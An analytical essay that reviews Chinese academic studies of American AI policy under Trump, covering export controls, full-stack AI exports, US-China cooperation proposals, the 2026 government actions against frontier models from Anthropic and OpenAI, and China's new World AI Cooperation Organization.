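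This one does damage the argument, because the rule is one of only two main examples of economic nationalism in the paper (the other is a March 2025 change to chip subsidies), and it shows Biden doing what Lu and Cai present as new under Trump. The US plan itself contains better evidence, as it recommends that the domestic AI computing stack be "built on American products".

Their third pillar has the same weakness. They cite a Justice Department rule restricting the flow of sensitive data to China, but it was published on 8 January 2025, twelve days before Trump took office. The previous Congress passed the defence authorisation act they mention, and their footnote for a "2025" military command plan leads to an announcement from March 2022. Much of the evidence therefore predates Trump's return and fits Hine and Floridi's case for continuity better than a claim about a new stage, though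 the pillars may still describe American policy well enough.

### From staying ahead to locking in the gap

Lu and Cai's boldest claim is that the American aim has moved from "continuing to lead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). They argue that the United States could be content with a relative lead while its models were a generation ahead. Once Chinese models performed about as well, a relative lead no longer guaranteed an advantage, so in their view Washington set out to create an absolute capability gap by building barriers that China could not cross.

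Some of the plan's language fits this account. *America's AI Action Plan* opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, and its third pillar calls for turning America's current advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The account's weak point is its date for the change. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in technologies such as advanced chips, and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". If the aim changed, it probably changed then, before DeepSeek's success and before the tech right had any power in the White House.

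The claim also depends on which gap Lu and Cai mean. They write that DeepSeek's R1 came close to Western models, or beat them, with a twentieth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. That comparison overstates R1's efficiency, because GPT-4 was almost two years older and training costs had fallen for everyone. But if the models were nearly equal, little gap was left to lock in. The argument is stronger for chips, where the American lead was much larger and most of the restrictions apply.

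Lu and Cai describe those restrictions as a "big yard with deep walls", a play on the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence", which meant strict controls on a few technologies. By late September 2025 the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, had 3,163 entries across all countries. The rule of 29 September extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In November, Washington suspended that rule for a year under a trade truce with Beijing. Lu and Cai also claim that the Commerce Department brought cloud computing, model weights and advanced algorithms under licensing in March 2025, but they cite no source.

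Nvidia's H20 chip is the hardest case for Lu and Cai. In April 2025 the United States put it and a similar AMD chip under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse export licences unless there is a strong reason to grant them. Sales resumed in July, but Lu and Cai say the companies had to give the American government about 15 per cent of the revenue and accept location checks and limits on re-export.

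They call this a tactical loosening that left the blockade in place. They argue that the extra conditions raised costs and made the chips easier to trace, while the sales took customers from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The argument is reasonable, and Beijing may have shared the concern about dependence, since it discouraged companies from buying the H20. But the argument is hard to reconcile with their section title, "from technology control to comprehensive blockade". And if both a ban and a sale show that America wants to lock in its lead, it is difficult to think of a decision that would count against the theory. The simpler explanation is the conflict they had already identified between their own pillars. Nvidia wanted revenue, security officials wanted restrictions, and the administration compromised.

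### China's response and the room for cooperation

Lu and Cai expect no early end to decoupling and describe a three-part Chinese strategy. At home, the state is funding a self-reliant industry. They cite a national AI fund, Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for self-reliance, and an alliance of nearly ten chip and model companies, formed at the Shanghai conference to agree on common hardware and software standards.

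Open-source models are the technical part, which the authors call "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车). Developers abroad improve the models, and code travels over the internet, so a chip embargo cannot stop it. More than ten thousand models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen series. The argument is strong on distribution but weaker on training, since the next Qwen or DeepSeek model still needs chips.

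The last part is diplomacy, conducted through the UN, data centres in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and free models for developing countries. Lu and Cai are franker here than the state press. Global Times had complained when a foreign expert described two camps in July, but Lu and Cai come close to describing them. They present the Chinese plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization as part of the answer to American exclusion, and as standing alongside the "closed system" that the United States leads.

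The paper then turns to what the two governments could still do together. Lu and Cai concede that official cooperation will be extremely difficult under Trump, and propose a limited programme:

- red lines for deepfakes, autonomous weapons and AI-driven attacks
- a crisis hotline on the Cold War model, with regular high-level contact
- compatible methods for safety assessment and model testing
- joint research on generative AI and other advanced fields
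- continued dialogue among academics, companies and other non-official groups

Lu and Cai justify the programme by arguing that a mistake with military AI could set off a chain of reactions that neither country could control. They say AI makes each side's forces harder to assess, so each assumes the worst, and automated systems leave less time to correct an error. They also point to agreements between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in 2023 and Lima in 2024, and to a first official dialogue on AI in May 2024. They leave out the most useful precedent, the two leaders' agreement at Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the clearest red line the two countries had drawn on military AI.

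The hotline looks the most realistic of the official proposals, because it requires little trust and reveals no technology. Red lines are harder. Lu and Cai stress that outsiders cannot see what a military AI system does, but they do not explain how either side would verify the other's compliance. Joint research seems the least likely, because the US plan calls for protective measures against "strategic adversaries" even in basic research and higher education. Testing faces a similar problem, because American officials were to examine Chinese models for censorship and backdoors, not work with the developers on a common method.

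The authors are too pessimistic about UN negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. They write that the negotiations formally stopped in 2024 and treat this as a sign that AI competition is destroying trust, but the UN expert group on these weapons kept meeting in 2025. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an international instrument without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

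Hine and Floridi also expect some cooperation to survive, but for an economic reason. The two countries depend on each other for rare earths and semiconductors, so a full separation may not be practical. Lu and Cai put more hope in people outside government. They recall that Harvard, Tsinghua and Microsoft's research arm kept working together through the worst of Trump's first term. But they also describe tighter American visa rules and more political scrutiny of joint research, which may make such work harder to repeat.

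## Fudan University's studies of American AI power

By 2026 Chinese scholars could compare the US plan with Washington's later actions. Two texts from Fudan University in Shanghai do this, and both treat the plan as one document in a longer series. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies, and Wang Yibo, a master's student, wrote the first for the journal Contemporary China and World (当代中国与世界). Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance prepared the second for the World AI Conference in July. The texts are not fully independent, since Wang worked on both and Cai is a researcher at Yao's centre.

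### AI as state power and presidential power

In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power", 2026), Cai and Wang argue that Barack Obama, Trump in his first term and Joe Biden all treated AI as a tool and wanted America to lead in it. Their policies moved between promoting the technology and regulating it. Obama's officials mostly studied it, Trump's first administration funded research and removed rules, and Biden gave risk about as much weight as development.

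Cai and Wang believe that a "power logic" (权力逻辑) has dominated since Trump's return. Trump counts AI leadership itself as part of state power, alongside economic output and military spending. He also uses AI policy to display his presidential power by cancelling Biden's rules, demanding "unbiased" models and choosing officials for their loyalty. Finally, AI has become a goal of policy as well as an instrument, with the United States seeking a complete American supply chain at home and a global ecosystem under its leadership abroad.

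The contrast with earlier presidents is less sharp than this suggests. Cai and Wang themselves write that Trump's first administration already saw AI as a key tool for consolidating American technological hegemony, and that Biden's saw it as a central field in the contest between democracy and authoritarianism. It is unclear what a government would do differently if it saw AI as power itself. The claim about Trump's personal power is more distinctive and easier to test, because it implies that he will sometimes choose control over technical progress or safety.

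### The material, social and international foundations

This power rests materially on computing, chips and energy. Cai and Wang's evidence includes the Stargate data centres, a rise in the tax credit for chipmakers from 25 to 35 per cent, and the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 national programme, led by the Energy Department, to use AI in science. Here they cite the order on data-centre permits that Trump signed the day the US plan came out, but not the plan itself, although its second pillar covers much of the same ground. They also count $33 billion in grants to chip companies, but that money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in 2022.

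The social foundation is education, retraining and the wider use of AI at work. The US plan does appear here, through its proposals for a research hub on AI and employment, tax incentives and rapid retraining. Cai and Wang add AI-Ready America, a March 2026 programme that offers up to $1 million a year to a coordinating centre in each state. They write that earlier presidents saw such measures as support for the technology, while Trump sees them as part of a system of power. They give little evidence for this distinction, and the content of a retraining course would not show which view was behind it.

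The plan matters most to the international foundation of exports, alliances and standards. Cai and Wang quote the plan's offer to sell the full American stack to countries that join America's alliance, and describe how Washington pursued the offer in 2026. In February Washington proposed a "Tech Corps" of Americans who would help developing countries use American hardware and software. On 16 March the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose full-stack packages.

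Cai and Wang conclude that Washington now chooses partners by whether they adopt American technology and obey US export controls, and no longer by whether they share its values. The partnership with the United Arab Emirates supports this conclusion. But the plan also aims to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies, and Cai and Wang themselves quote its call for open models founded on American values.

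The Fudan studies' best evidence that Washington is concentrating power at home dates from after the plan. The plan was cautious about state AI laws, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to review those laws and allowed the Commerce Department to suspend some funding to states. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national law that would bar states from regulating AI development.

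### How full-stack export could create dependence

Cai and Wang's main example of American power abroad is what could happen to a country that buys a full-stack package:

1. The country gets American technology, computing power and skilled people.
2. It also accepts the technical standards and the wider ecosystem that come with them.
3. Chips, data centres and other key equipment are hard to replace once they are in use, so the country's infrastructure comes to depend on American technology.
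4. The country loses its say over standards, supply chains and data rules.
5. It ends up helping to spread rules that Washington made alone, and the world moves towards parallel systems that work badly together.

The third step is the strongest, at least for hardware, because a government that has paid for a data centre will not want to pay for another, and its engineers will have built their software around its chips. Models are easier to change. For example, Yao and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its model of South-East Asian languages.

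The fourth step does not follow from the third. A buyer with money or energy to offer can bargain and can deal with both powers. The Emirates have their American partnership, but Yao and colleagues note that a university there built a reasoning model on Qwen and that Alibaba runs two data centres in Dubai. Poorer countries are less able to do either, so the argument fits them better. The argument is also still a forecast, because Cai and Wang do not name any country that has bought a full package.

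The same reasoning applies to Chinese suppliers. Yao and colleagues describe a Malaysian company that runs its AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a "sovereign" cloud in Cambodia that uses Huawei's technology. They present both as examples of autonomy, but replacing Huawei's equipment would probably be no easier than replacing Nvidia's. Cai and Wang advise China to coordinate standards with developing countries, which is close to what they criticise the United States for doing.

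### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the control of new models

Cai and Wang use two cases to argue that Trump puts power first. Both involve Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In March 2026, Anthropic objected to the armed forces using its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and barred its own staff and contractors from using Claude in related projects. Cai and Wang argue that Trump saw the objections as a challenge to his power.

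The power explanation fits this case well. A simpler explanation is that the military, like most large buyers, wanted to decide for itself how to use what it bought, but that would explain only the end of a contract, and the department went much further. Cai and Wang also report that American forces used Claude in operations in Venezuela and the Middle East that year, so commanders evidently trusted it.

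Cai and Wang's argument fits the second case less well. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into a complete attack with little human guidance. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of new models. Cai and Wang see the possible review as the other half of the power logic, under which Trump frees companies that strengthen him and restrains technology that might threaten him.

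But almost any government would worry about such a model. According to Yao and colleagues, Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during its first month of closed testing. Cai and Wang also write that Trump sets no minimum safety standard for AI, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a planned safety review.

They finished the article in May, so the events of June are a fair test of it. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order required the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a process for developers to ask voluntarily whether an unreleased model was covered. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order expressly does not authorise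 "mandatory governmental licensing".

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. Amazon's chief executive soon warned the White House that users might get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Sophia Cai and Cheyenne Haslett's Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026). Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, as Cody recounts in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards.

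OpenAI faced pressure too. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration reportedly completed its review framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

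Security concerns explain much of this. Officials acted after a specific warning and lifted the controls once Anthropic had added safeguards. They also restricted OpenAI, which had signed an agreement with the Pentagon in May, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. If Washington mainly wanted foreigners to depend on American AI, cutting them off overnight was a poor way to do it. RANE warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

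The history of the June order is also evidence against the claim about Trump's personal power. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the text as almost identical to a draft that Trump had declined to sign because it was too regulatory. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. If Trump had wanted as much control as possible over AI companies, he would presumably have preferred the first version. The post presents the order as a victory for officials concerned about safety over Sacks and his allies.

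Security concern explains less about how the government acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and mentions the suspicion that officials were punishing a company they disliked. The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law "a strained fit" and notes that Trump's own Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden rule that would have covered model weights. Unpublished rules give officials wide discretion over companies, whatever the reasons for the rules. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, similarly warned that a White House able to hold up a model's release could extract concessions from its developer, and that Washington could come to resemble Beijing.

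Security probably explains why Washington intervened, but Cai and Wang's theory better explains why it used secret rules and orders to individual companies. They also rightly wrote in May that Trump's policy was not a simple choice between regulation and freedom. The tech-right explanation emphasizes deregulation, so it fits what happened in June less well. The weakness of power logic is that it can explain both freeing a company and restraining it, since either could serve Trump's power. Cai and Wang do not explain how to predict which he will choose.

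### Yao and colleagues on the rivalry

Yao and colleagues write that the American aim has moved from a relative lead over China to an "absolute capability gap", a claim close to Lu and Cai's about locking in the gap. They cite Trump's January 2025 order on AI, the US plan and the Genesis Mission as evidence. All three show an ambition to dominate, but none of the passages they cite specifies how large the lead should be.

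The Fudan researchers' account of the plan is mostly accurate. They correctly describe its three pillars and its call for the United States and its allies to win the AI race. But they write that, according to the plan, competition with China will centre on chip manufacturing, power grids and scientific data. The plan has sections on all three but contains no such forecast. It mentions China in connection with only one of them, the grid, in the introduction to its infrastructure pillar.

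The second claim, that American policy swings between security and trade, is better supported. For example, Washington repeatedly adjusted its restrictions on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Companies lobbied the administration, arguing that a long suspension could cost them tens of billions of dollars, and it then moved to relax the rules. Yao and colleagues think officials and politicians who put security first could still reverse the decision.

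This account of chip policy is more convincing than that of Lu and Cai, who treated the sale of a weaker chip, the H20, as a tactic within a blockade. But it undermines the first claim. A government determined to build a gap that China could never close would not respond to exporters' complaints by letting China buy better chips. Yao and colleagues make the two claims within a few paragraphs of each other and do not try to reconcile them.

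In an earlier article, *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (2025), Cai considered whether AI takes the two powers beyond the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and an established one tend towards war. Cai described "symbiotic competition", in which shared supply chains, common dangers and international research communities limit how far the rivals can go. Nvidia's dependence on Chinese customers is one example. The 2026 article gives these limits much less attention, although they would help to explain why Trump does not always choose the option that gives Washington the most control.

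Citing Stanford's AI Index, Yao and colleagues also report that in March 2026 the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 per cent, and that the two countries had "effectively converged". If Washington was pursuing an absolute gap, then, it had not achieved one in models. But the comparison predates Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, and one overall figure may hide a larger American lead in a particular field, such as cybersecurity.

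Their third claim is that the rivalry narrows the choices of smaller countries. Once a country joins one power's ecosystem, its standards, data flows and compliance rules make it hard to leave, and the country has little influence over the agenda in international negotiations. The lack of influence is hard to dispute, but the lock-in is less certain, because two competing suppliers can also give a buyer more options than one. Some of the report's own examples, such as Singapore's change of model and India's and Brazil's national AI programmes, suggest that countries still have options. Their choices are narrowest for the most advanced chips, where American controls matter most.

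### The Chinese plan after a year

Yao and colleagues count four kinds of progress since July 2025: UN and regional agreements, open models, infrastructure and training, and practical applications. The progress on open models is the most impressive. By February 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times and made over 200,000 derivatives. A team in Uganda had also used Qwen to build a model for 31 local languages. A Chinese weather-warning system was operating in seven countries by April. Training was on a smaller scale, with 38 participants from 21 countries at one workshop in Shanghai.

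Much of this has only a loose connection to the Chinese plan. The UN resolution on capacity building that the team cites came from the General Assembly's 78th session, which ended in September 2024. The list of public goods also includes TikTok's servers in Thailand, self-driving trucks at a British port and a humanoid robot at a trade show in the United States. These are ordinary business activities that the companies might well have pursued without any plan. The team gives no baseline for separating the plan's effects from growth already under way, though it concedes that some projects are still unproven.

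In July 2026, all 193 United Nations member states met in Geneva for the first global dialogue on AI governance, with a first report from the new scientific panel, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Chinese plan had supported both the dialogue and the panel, but China can claim only part of the credit because they belong to all the member states.

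The World AI Cooperation Organization is more clearly China's achievement. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, joined them on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the first signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support matters because the organisation will be independent of the UN, which China, in its plan, calls the main channel for governing AI.

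In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members at the time covered nearly half the world's territory and population. SESEC adds that most of them have limited technical capabilities, and that it is unclear whether they will shape the organisation's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones. Cai and Wang raise the same concern about American exports.

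The organisation had also done little by late 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said the organisation had 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify. The ministry was still describing the organisation as something China was working to set up.
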